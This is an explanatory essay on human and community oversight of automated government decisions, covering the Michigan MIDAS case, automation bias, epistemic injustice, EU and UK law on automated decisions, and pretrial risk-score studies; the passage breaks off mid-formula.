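# Human and community oversight of automated public decisions, and what social epistemology would change

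## What human and community oversight are meant to achieve

Governments use algorithms to help decide who receives benefits, which families a child welfare agency investigates, who waits for trial in jail and where police patrol. Human oversight means that an official reviews the algorithm's output in individual cases. Community oversight means that the people a system affects, or bodies that speak for them, help judge whether and how a government should use it. Both are meant to address the worry that a computer's output will settle a case that the person concerned could have explained.

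*Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, describes a case from Michigan. The state's unemployment insurance agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged claimants for fraud and sent them automated questionnaires, often to mailboxes nobody was checking. When claimants didn't answer, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any official's involvement, so those with a good explanation lost money before anyone heard it.

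### What the algorithm does, and why officials have discretion

Crootof and colleagues define an algorithm broadly, as a set of instructions that a computer carries out when something triggers it. Some systems in public use are short lists of hand-written rules, and others are statistical models fitted to past cases. A scoring system assigns a person a number or a risk band, as COMPAS does when it estimates for an American court how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A flagging system picks some files for closer attention, and the agency may never look at the rest. A deciding system, such as MIDAS, produces an outcome that takes effect automatically.

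These labels are less clear-cut than they look. If an agency suspends payment whenever the computer flags a file, the flag is already a decision in its effect on a claimant who needs the money for rent. An early automated step can also narrow the choices left to the official at the end of the process, even when that official signs the letter.

Officials had room for judgment long before automation, because legislatures write rules for classes of people and cannot foresee every case. Someone has to decide whether an illness excuses a late form, or whether a cluttered home is dangerous. There is still a serious case for firm rules, which treat like cases alike, take little effort to apply, and give prejudiced officials less room to act on their prejudice. The case for discretion is that rules leave out facts that can matter. Crootof and colleagues illustrate this with a medical risk calculator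 that assumes doctors can give a blood transfusion if they need to. The assumption is sensible for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can correct for it. They also cite a public example, criminal sentencing, where guidelines save time but do not cover every mitigating fact, so judges sometimes depart from them.

The same article warns against tailoring decisions too much. Every case differs in some respect, and if officials tailor every decision, the agency loses the equal treatment and efficiency it adopted the algorithm to get, and possibly some accuracy as well. A promise of human review therefore leaves open how often the reviewer should disagree with the algorithm. The rate of disagreement alone doesn't show whether the review is working. A reviewer who never disagrees may be approving results without checking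 them or may have an excellent algorithm, while one who disagrees half the time may be catching real errors or bringing back the inconsistency that the algorithm was supposed to remove.

### The human in the loop

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, traces the phrase "human-in-the-loop" to the engineering study of supervisory control, in which a human operator supervises and maintains an otherwise automatic process and handles exceptions. In public administration, the phrase describes a design in which a person reviews or makes each decision that an algorithm informs. The reviewer is the official who sees the algorithm's output and may accept or reject it. An override is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the algorithm's recommendation.

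Monitoring a running system is a different job. Writers on automation often say that a monitor is "on" the loop and a reviewer "in" it, and that a process with no human involvement has its humans "off" the loop. A monitor watches error rates and complaints and can retune the system or switch it off, but need never open a particular claimant's file. That makes a practical difference. A monitor may find out that one fraud flag in ten is wrong without learning whose it is. A reviewer may put one claimant's case right and have no idea that the same fault runs through thousands of others. (The boundary varies between writers: Crootof and colleagues define the human in the loop as an individual involved in "a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm", and they count some people whom others would call monitors.)

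Their definition does not require the person to be good at the job, or even able to do it. Other scholars insist that a human is in the loop only if they have meaningful influence, and that merely signing off on the output does not count. Crootof and her co-authors leave this condition out on purpose because they want to describe the law as it is, and the law regularly puts people into automated processes without making sure they can do what lawmakers want from them. They cite a count of more than forty government policies that now require some kind of human involvement.

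They also think the definition is misleading, including their own version. People choose the training data, frame the question the system answers, set its thresholds and decide what follows from a result. Lawmakers who look only at the last person in the chain will try to regulate that person, who can do only what their skills, resources and software allow.

### What the reviewer is for

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say what they want the person in the loop to do, and that without this nobody can tell whether adding one has worked. They list nine possible roles: corrective, resilience, justificatory, dignitary, accountability, stand-in, friction, "warm body" and interface. One official may fill several roles at once, and some roles have nothing to do with making decisions more accurate.

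Correction is the most obvious aim, and it covers three separate tasks. The simplest is to catch factual mistakes. In Michigan, a later audit found that 93 percent of the fraud findings MIDAS made alone were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those involving a human reviewer. It is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the reviewers, since the cases that reached them may have been different to begin with. An error rate of 44 percent, after a person has looked at the file and the accusation, also reflects poorly on review.

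The second corrective task is judging the individual case, as the physician does with the transfusion, where the algorithm's answer may be right for the population but wrong for this person. The third is correcting bias, where a result may fit the data well and still reproduce an injustice recorded in the data. *Humans in the Loop* gives the example of facial recognition, which has had higher error rates for Black women than for white men. Lawmakers in the European Union and Colorado may have had such disparities in mind when they required a person to verify a match. People disagree about what counts as bias that needs correcting, and a reviewer who sees cases one at a time is badly placed to notice it. A caseworker can notice that a payslip contradicts the computer's income figure, but would need to compare many files to notice that the computer treats immigrants' payslips as less reliable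 than other people's.

People in a justificatory role give reasons for decisions. A claimant who knows why the agency refused her can accept the decision or contest it, and a legal system is legitimate partly because people can tell their own story and answer the other side's. Many algorithms cannot supply a usable reason, and with some models even the designers cannot reconstruct one. A person can always supply one, but an official who does not understand the score can still write a fluent paragraph defending it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. This suggests that human involvement might make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the explanation is true. The effect may be limited, though, because in the same study the source of the data affected people's views far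 more than who or what had decided.

Respect for dignity is harder to define. The argument is that a government treats a person as an object, or as the sum of her records, when it lets a machine decide something important about her. On a strong version of the argument, the mere presence of a human shows respect. On a weaker version, which Crootof and her colleagues find more palatable, the human matters because of what he does, such as hearing her circumstances or letting her contest the result. An official who approves four hundred files in an afternoon still shows some respect on the strong version, but might show none on the weaker one. The weaker version seems better here, since it is difficult to see how somebody who has not read a claimant's letter shows her respect. Some sceptics doubt the whole idea, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called the strong objection to automated decisions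 "neo-Luddite".

The remaining purpose usually given for oversight is to carry responsibility. An agency should not be able to escape blame by pointing at its software, so the law attaches the decision to a named person. *Humans in the Loop* argues that this is fair only if the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, the official becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the part of a system that absorbs the blame when it fails and so protects the technology and the people who built or bought it. The article's starkest example is the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, although a confusing new navigation system had let the crew transfer steering control without knowing it. The Navy then committed nearly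 half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a study of how such designs fail, makes a similar criticism of British and European law. It argues that failures are often outside the reviewer's control and that the law should avoid making the reviewer a scapegoat.

Among the other roles, a resilience role has the person take over when the system breaks down. A friction role slows the process down, which can help where speed causes harm. Warm-body roles protect jobs, and interface roles help the public use the system. A stand-in role shows that somebody did something about automation, whether or not any useful work follows. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop now fill this role.

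Reviewers who are supposed to correct the computer have to contend with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop checking it, despite contrary evidence. A caseworker may enter the computer's figure even though she has a payslip that contradicts it, or she may never open the file because the computer raised no alarm. Even diligent caseworkers can make these mistakes, because agreeing takes one click, an override may take a written justification, and a tool that is usually right gives its users little reward for checking. Automation also tends to leave people with the tasks they do worst, and Crootof and her co-authors mention sustained vigilance as one of them. Relying on a good tool becomes a bias when people give no weight to contrary evidence they have at hand. In a benefits office, that evidence is very often the claimant's own account.

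This is one reason Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn against what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to add a human because an algorithm lacks some human strength, and to assume that the combination has the strengths of both. A person working with an algorithm does a different job from a person working alone, and may do it worse. Crootof, Kaminski and Price advise regulating the combined system, including its screens, its staffing and the time it allows.

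### The community in the loop

Even a conscientious reviewer takes the system's purpose as given. She can question whether a particular family belongs on the high-risk list, but the review screen has no option for questioning whether the agency should keep such a list.

Rahwan, a computer scientist then at the MIT Media Lab, gives the human in the loop two functions, to spot and correct misbehaviour and to be someone whom others can hold to account. Both work well when everyone wants the same thing, as passengers and airline do when a pilot oversees an autopilot, but they do not help when people disagree about the goal. In such cases, he argues, society first has to settle which trade-offs it accepts between values such as security and privacy, and then who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens. He summarises this as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL stands for society-in-the-loop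 and HITL for human-in-the-loop. The contract is the agreement among the affected parties, and the loop includes ways of checking that the algorithm complies with it.

His examples are mostly large consumer technologies, such as self-driving cars and news feeds, and one of his methods for finding out what society wants is to ask very many people. An online survey he helped build had collected more than 30 million decisions about how a driverless car should act in a moral dilemma. Consulting society as a whole is less suitable for public benefits, because most voters will never receive a fraud notice and may be content with a system whose errors fall on the few who do.

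*Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (Shen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) is a short position paper that draws on theories of the public sphere and reports no trial. Shen and her colleagues hold that there are several publics with competing interests rather than a single public, and that a public often does not exist until an issue brings strangers together. They think people should reach decisions through discussion, not by adding up individual preferences as a survey does. In their example, COMPAS, courts may care most about overall accuracy, while defendants may care more about the false positive rate, the share of people who would not have reoffended but whom the tool marks as likely to. Shen and her colleagues would have these groups discuss the conflict openly and explain themselves to each other, rather than look for the correct measure or take a majority vote. They accept that the groups may not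 reach consensus but do not say who would then decide, which is a large gap for an agency that has to set a threshold by some date.

*Community-in-the-loop* (Häußermann and Lütge, 2021), a paper about companies, argues that the ethics of AI needs business ethics because the field has paid too little attention to the commercial setting in which firms build these systems and to the deep conflicts of values that the systems provoke. The point about conflicts of values applies easily to government, but government agencies don't operate in a commercial setting. An unhappy customer can sometimes go to another firm, while a person on unemployment benefit has only one agency to apply to, and that agency can also take money from her wages. In government, then, community-in-the-loop has to mean a more demanding design, in which the people a system affects, or bodies meant to speak for them, take part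 in judging whether and how the government uses it.

Such a design can serve three purposes. Distinguishing them is useful because an institution may achieve only one and claim credit for all three.

One aim of oversight is to learn about harm. People who live under a system know things about it that its designers do not, such as that the questionnaires go to a mailbox nobody opens. There is some evidence that ordinary participants notice many of a system's problems. Pallett, mapping 77 cases of public engagement with algorithms in British public services between 2013 and 2020, found that participants expected benefits in many of them but also raised concerns that matched much of the scholarly criticism. Participants also worried that the algorithmic approach might close off other ways of delivering a policy, a point that a technical audit could easily miss. The mapping shows that by 2020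 governments and others in Britain had plenty of such testimony available, though that does not mean they acted on it.

The second purpose of oversight is consent. Under Rahwan's social contract, a system that governs people needs their agreement, whatever its error rate. But it is difficult to consent on behalf of others. If a panel of twelve people agrees to a fraud model, a claimant outside the panel whom the model wrongly accuses still hasn't agreed to it. If Shen and her colleagues are right that there are many publics rather than one, it also matters a great deal who chose the panel.

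The third purpose is to provide the power to stop a system, or at least to make the government change it. Timing matters a great deal, because an agency that has signed a contract and trained its staff has strong reasons to treat objections as suggestions for improvement. Georgetown Law's *Mechanisms for Including Publics in Administrative Governance* (2025) recommends that participation begin when an agency sets its agenda and continue through monitoring and enforcement, which it says would require money and some reorganisation inside the agencies. *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"* (Styles, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism from the perspective of community research, treating ethical AI as a matter of power, belief and timing as well as technical design. An advisory meeting held after the launch can still gather knowledge, but it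 gives nobody a veto.

### Testimony, and the ways it can fail

Both designs depend on testimony and uptake. Testimony is what a person says or submits as a source of knowledge about their own case or a system's effects. Uptake is an institution's taking that testimony into account so that it can change a decision. Social epistemology studies how, and how well, people and institutions gain knowledge from one another. Its most useful tools for this subject come from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who uses the term epistemic injustice for a wrong done to someone "in their capacity as a knower". Black feminist writers had explored similar themes before her.

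Fricker's (2007) chapter *Testimonial Injustice* describes a form of epistemic injustice in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. Her best-known example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose truthful evidence cannot overcome the white jurors' beliefs about Black men. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* mentions other grounds for prejudice, including gender, political identity and social class, and class is almost always relevant in a benefits office.

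Hermeneutical injustice arises before the question of belief. People suffer it when they cannot make sense of an experience, or make it understood, because shared concepts for it are unfairly lacking. Fricker's example in the same book concerns a benefits claim. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor had repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she had no accepted name for what had driven her out, gave personal reasons, and lost the claim. Women who had met to talk about experiences like hers brought the term "sexual harassment" into use shortly afterwards. A sympathetic official would have been of limited help to Wood, because neither of them had a term for what had happened and the form presumably had no place to record it.

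Automated systems fit these definitions imperfectly. Suppose automation bias leads a caseworker to set aside a claimant's true account because the computer contradicts it, and the caseworker would have done the same to anyone. The claimant receives too little credibility, but not because of prejudice, so on a strict reading of Fricker there is no testimonial injustice. If the computer contradicts her because its designers trained it on years of decisions that treated people like her with suspicion, prejudice has entered through the training data, though the caseworker may have none. In *Epistemic Injustice and Government Information Systems*, Hulstijn, Dong and Markovich respond to cases of automated government decisions by adding distributional and content-focused injustice to Fricker's two forms.

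*Testimonial Injustice in Governmental AI Systems* (2023), a book chapter about systems that test or contest what people tell the state, starts instead from what happens to the testimony. It identifies three manoeuvres. Obviation makes testimony unnecessary because the agency decides from records. MIDAS is close to a pure case, since the agency could reach its finding even if the claimant said nothing. Diminishment leaves the testimony in the file but gives it less weight. A risk score can do this to a parent's explanation if the official reads the explanation in light of the score. Impugnment attacks the testimony directly by examining whether the speaker is truthful, as a supposed lie detector in a border interview would.

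Each manoeuvre would defeat a different safeguard. A right to submit evidence does little against diminishment, because the agency already has the evidence. Training officials to listen without prejudice, which is close to Fricker's own remedy, does nothing about obviation when no official is listening. The chapter similarly argues that more virtuous practice will not easily cure these injustices, because they arise from people, software and procedure together, and that addressing them requires changes in how governments govern the systems.

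## Legal duties to keep a human in the decision

Many countries have modelled their rules for automated decisions on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of benefits or a demand for repayment would ordinarily count.

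There are three exceptions. As the law firm TLT explains, an organisation may leave the decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it. Public agencies will mostly rely on the third, since a claimant has no contract with the benefits office and can hardly refuse consent to the only office that pays her. Under the first two exceptions, the person affected has at least the right to have a human intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the decision. Under the third, Article 22 requires the authorising law to contain "suitable measures" to protect her but lets the legislature choose them.

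### What "solely" covers

Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that on a literal reading any nominal human involvement takes a decision outside the rule. An agency could then avoid the restriction by having a caseworker click "approve" on every file. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this by advising that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the British regulator warned against rubber-stamping. But this guidance on how to read the law did not change the text of Article 22.

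The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed the loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. According to the National Law Review, the court rejected this argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The CJEU left a German court to determine whether German law contained a valid exception.

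Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the CJEU's ruling depended heavily on the German court's factual finding that a low SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection if the score did not count as a decision. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the agency that understood the score would not have to explain it.

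The ruling matters for government because many public algorithms only provide advice to officials. If a benefits office refuses nearly everyone whom an outside contractor scores as high risk, the contractor's score may legally count as the decision, even if it is officially only advice. This is an inference from a case about private contracts, and it is less clear what follows when one agency both calculates the score and acts on it. The ruling also makes the reviewer's conduct legally important. A record of almost no overrides could help show that officials draw strongly on the score, even if they had good reason to agree with it.

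The same court ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

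This kind of explanation helps people who have evidence to offer. A claimant who learns that the computer counted one month's overtime as her regular income knows which payslip to send. But she has to ask for the explanation, and her right to it is clearest when the decision falls under Article 22. If her caseworker gave the score real but modest weight, she may fall outside both rulings.

### Designing and staffing oversight under the EU AI Act

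The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act depends much less on the word "solely", because it covers systems that recommend as well as systems that decide. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these, including systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and various systems in policing, migration and the courts. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, who develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. A city that builds its own fraud model may be both provider and deployer.

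Article 14 is mainly about design. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, and the safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must deliver the system in a state that enables the overseer to:

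- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output in a particular situation;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These are duties to make oversight possible. A provider can satisfy much of the list with a good manual and an override button, and Article 14 does not itself require anyone to measure how often overseers catch a mistake. The duty on automation bias is especially weak, because people can be aware of a bias and still be subject to it. The research that Green reviews found that automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

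Article 14 has one much more concrete rule, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

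The deployer's central duty, as stated on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This goes further than Article 22, since a junior clerk who is not allowed to depart from the score plainly lacks authority. "Support" could be read to include enough time, but the requirement sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per file. The next paragraph of the article, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. An agency under pressure to clear a backlog therefore has considerable room to decide what support is necessary.

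Splitting the duties in this way also makes it easier for each side to assume that the other has dealt with a problem. *Interactive workshop* (2025), by the Dutch research group AlgoSoc, provides a little evidence of this. It describes a role-play in which participants acted as developers, reviewers and people subject to decisions. Each group tended to think that the others had more information and control, although the organisers had given all of them the same information. We cannot infer from a role-play at an academic workshop how common this is in real agencies.

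None of these duties applies to benefits offices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended Article 113, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. If a public authority's system is in service before its duties begin, the authority has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly after the duties begin. A benefits office could therefore use a fraud model on claimants for almost four more years before Article 14 applies to that model.

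The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it softened a more general duty in Article 4. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now "take measures to support" that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Overseers must still have the necessary competence. Proposals to amend the GDPR, part of the same legislative package, were still under negotiation when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

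### The British and Canadian versions

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into statute a test that the British regulator could previously only recommend. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers may make further rules on what counts as meaningful.

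The British law also permits more automation. Its tighter restrictions now cover significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, which would include many decisions on disability benefits. An organisation can generally automate other significant decisions fully if it informs the person and lets them make representations, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The law therefore sets a stricter test for what counts as human involvement, but requires that involvement from the outset in fewer cases.

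Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal agencies and grades systems by their likely impact. In the 2021 text that Green quotes, decisions with a "high" or "very high" impact require specific points of human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. Agencies can fully automate decisions at the lower levels. The government has since amended the directive but kept its four impact levels. The directive covers tools that assist officials as well as tools that replace them, so an agency cannot avoid it by having an official sign off on its decisions. Under the wording Green quotes, however, a caseworker who accepted every score would still be making the final decision.

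### False security and misplaced blame

Green collected 41 official documents from around the world that address human oversight of public algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and the other ten concerned American criminal risk assessments and a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. He sorted them by their central principle. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions (elsewhere in the article he counts 19), 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. All ten documents on the American tools are in the discretion group, so its size depends heavily on how he chose his material, and the figures can't be used to estimate how common each approach is worldwide.

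He argues that the "solely" rules miss most of the decisions people worry about. Judges and child welfare workers already make the final decision, so a ban on full automation changes nothing for them. Twelve of the laws in this group let a person request human intervention after an automated decision, but by then the harm may have happened, and many people will not know about the right or have the means to use it.

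None of the seven documents that use the word "meaningful" defines it precisely. Green finds three recurring elements in them: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand it, and must weigh all the relevant information without depending on its output. Article 14 now contains versions of the first two and a weaker version of the third, so his criticisms of the Commission's draft are still relevant to current EU law. He reads the research as showing that people usually override algorithms in the wrong cases, that explanations can make them trust a wrong answer more, and that a score draws their attention to whatever it measures. He cites one exception, an evaluation in which Allegheny County staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

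Green argues that if reviewers are this unreliable, requiring them gives a false sense of security and helps governments adopt algorithms they should have rejected. His example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score at sentencing. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, so it relied on judges to use their discretion and required a written list of concerns to accompany the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green thinks this is circular, because a score is useful only if it may change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so, and a judge's discretion doesn't improve it.

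He applies similar reasoning to overrides in general. If a tool leaves out something essential, or is so inaccurate that officials must frequently overrule it, the agency should fix it or stop using it. This is persuasive for a bad tool, but less so for one that works well in ordinary cases and fails in rare ones that nobody could have listed beforehand, such as the patient who refuses transfusions. A reviewer might help there if she can recognise the rare case, but whether she can is an empirical question.

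Green also argues that human oversight lets an agency praise its algorithm for outperforming people and then shift responsibility to those same people when critics find fault with it. The Austrian employment service, for example, promoted the objectivity and precision of a system that helped decide what support to offer jobseekers, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people objected. In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers who had used the match, with the chief citing "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and neither disciplined officer had chosen to buy it.

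The officers did have a duty to investigate properly, and Green accepts that they could have done better. But he argues that disciplining them leaves the decision to buy the tool unexamined. He adds that even perfect reviewers would not solve the problem, because some tools would be unjust even if they worked flawlessly, and good quality control would make those tools harder to oppose.

### Written justification and public approval

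Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency must justify a tool before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. He does not conclude that governments should leave these decisions to the algorithm alone.

In the first stage, the agency would justify its use of the algorithm in writing. Green suggests forbidding some uses outright, such as police facial recognition and predictive policing. For the rest, the agency asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. An algorithm counts as trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness and outsiders can examine its code and training data. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mainly on the algorithm,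 and too much human involvement might make the results worse. In the mixed cases, people decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

An agency that wants to combine the two must then test the combination. Green would test it first with laypeople in a laboratory, where experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the practitioners who will use the tool. The agency should put the tool into service only if both sets of results are good, and should keep monitoring how officials respond to it, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. An agency could use the same trials to compare ways of organising review, such as having officials record a provisional judgment before they see the score.

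In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and waits for approval by the public or a democratically accountable body. Green's model for cities is the local surveillance ordinance, under which an elected council votes on new technology. For state and federal agencies, he would adapt the American notice-and-comment procedure, which requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and justify its final rule in light of them.

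The nearest equivalent in EU law is probably the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act. Public bodies must carry out this assessment before they use many high-risk systems, and it must describe the planned human oversight. They notify a regulator of the results but do not need anyone's approval.

The proposal's main attraction is that it puts the burden of proof on the people who chose the system. One weakness is that it would test the algorithm, alone and combined with an official, but not unaided officials. They remain the default in the mixed cases, even though Green accepts that algorithms sometimes predict more accurately and fairly than they do. Laboratory trials may also miss how caseworkers decide at the end of a long day. A council vote can go against the few people who bear a system's errors, and Green calls robust public participation "an open challenge".

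### Is a human decision owed to the individual?

Green's evidence is mostly about whether human oversight produces better decisions. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), Reuben Binns defends human judgment on a different ground, individual justice, which requires officials to judge each person's case on its own merits, without generalising from other people's. A statistical model can only generalise, because even when more details about a claimant place her in a smaller group of similar people, it still predicts from what happened to the others. A person can consider whether a fact that nobody thought to record should matter. On this view, the state may owe a claimant human judgment even if an algorithm would make fewer mistakes on average.

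If Binns is right, showing that reviewers don't improve accuracy is not enough to justify removing them. Green agrees with much of this and cites Binns when he argues that some decisions need discretion. They disagree less about the principle than about what it supports. A reviewer who gives more weight to risk because she has seen a risk score is no longer judging the case purely on its merits. Individual justice is therefore a good reason to have a person decide, but a much weaker reason to have a person check a score. It could even be a reason not to show the reviewer the score.

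Applying the principle can also harm people. If human decisions lead to more false accusations of fraud than a well-tested model would, the people falsely accused will have had their cases judged individually, but they might reasonably have preferred the lower risk of error. Green, citing Aziz Huq's work, suggests that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

The argument seems to us strongest where the rule calls for judgment, as when an official must decide whether a parent's illness excuses a missed appointment. It is weak where the question is whether two income figures match. Even then, the claimant may know why they don't match, and she needs a way to explain this to someone with the authority to act on it. Letting claimants request a human decision would respect their preferences, but it would help only those who know they can ask.

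## Judges and pretrial risk scores

American criminal courts have supplied a lot of evidence on whether a reviewer can recognise the cases that an algorithm gets wrong. Soon after an arrest, a judge or court commissioner decides whether the defendant can go home to wait for trial. Some defendants must first deposit money, known as cash bail, and those who can't raise it stay in jail even though they haven't been convicted. Others need only promise to come back, which many courts call release on own recognizance and Wisconsin calls a signature bond.

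### How the score reaches the judge

Dozens of American jurisdictions give their judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that researchers developed with money from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It separately estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, to be arrested again, and to be arrested for a violent offence. The first two estimates run from 1 to 6, and the third is a yes-or-no flag. All three are based on the defendant's age and eight items of criminal history, mainly past convictions and missed court dates. The developers used past cases to decide how much weight to give each factor. They left out race and gender, but two people who behave alike can still have different records if the police watch one person's neighbourhood more closely than the other's.

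A second step, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own framework to suit its laws, its resources and the risks its officials will tolerate. Two counties could therefore give the same defendant the same scores but opposite recommendations. The judge receives the scores, the nine facts and the past events behind them, and the recommendation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, and must by law also consider factors such as the defendant's ties to the community.

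PBS Wisconsin describes one such hearing, for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over a violent attack on his fiancée. A law intern for the prosecution asked for $300 in cash, and a public defender asked for a signature bond. The presiding official called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant release. The score seems to have decided the outcome, but a single hearing can't show what the official would have done without it.

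### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

In 2011, a Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions and made release without money bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare judges' decisions before and after the law. Judges substantially changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released from jail rose only a little. Over the following years, judges drifted back towards their earlier practice. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for different trends across regions.

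The law applied to everyone at once and came with other criminal justice reforms, so it is hard to separate the effect of the score from other changes. The study's great advantage is that it covers a long period, because an hour-long experiment cannot show that judges lose interest in a tool after two years.

### The Dane County trial

A trial in Dane County provides stronger evidence about cause and effect. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, the county gave judges the PSA in half of its first appearance hearings and withheld it in the rest. Court staff numbered cases in order of arrival, and a case's number determined whether the judge received the score, which made the allocation essentially random. When the judge had the score, so did the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. The trial therefore measures the score's effect on the whole hearing, including the lawyers' arguments, and not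 only its effect on the judge.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. Judges who didn't see the recommendation made a different decision from it about 30 percent of the time. Showing it to judges raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). A preprint with the same title (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the underlying counts, which show that judges did not simply follow the recommendations. Judges who saw a recommendation of cash bail ordered a signature bond anyway in 162 of 335 cases, almost half. Those who saw a recommendation of a signature bond demanded cash in only 70 of 613.

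Finding out whether the decisions improved is harder. The researchers count a release as an error if the defendant is arrested again, and a bail order as an error if the defendant, released on a signature bond instead, would not have been. Nobody can observe the second kind of error, because the judge did demand bail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Random allocation offers a way round it. The error rate in either group is:

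*share released and then arrested again + (share who would have no new arrest if released − share released with no new arrest)*

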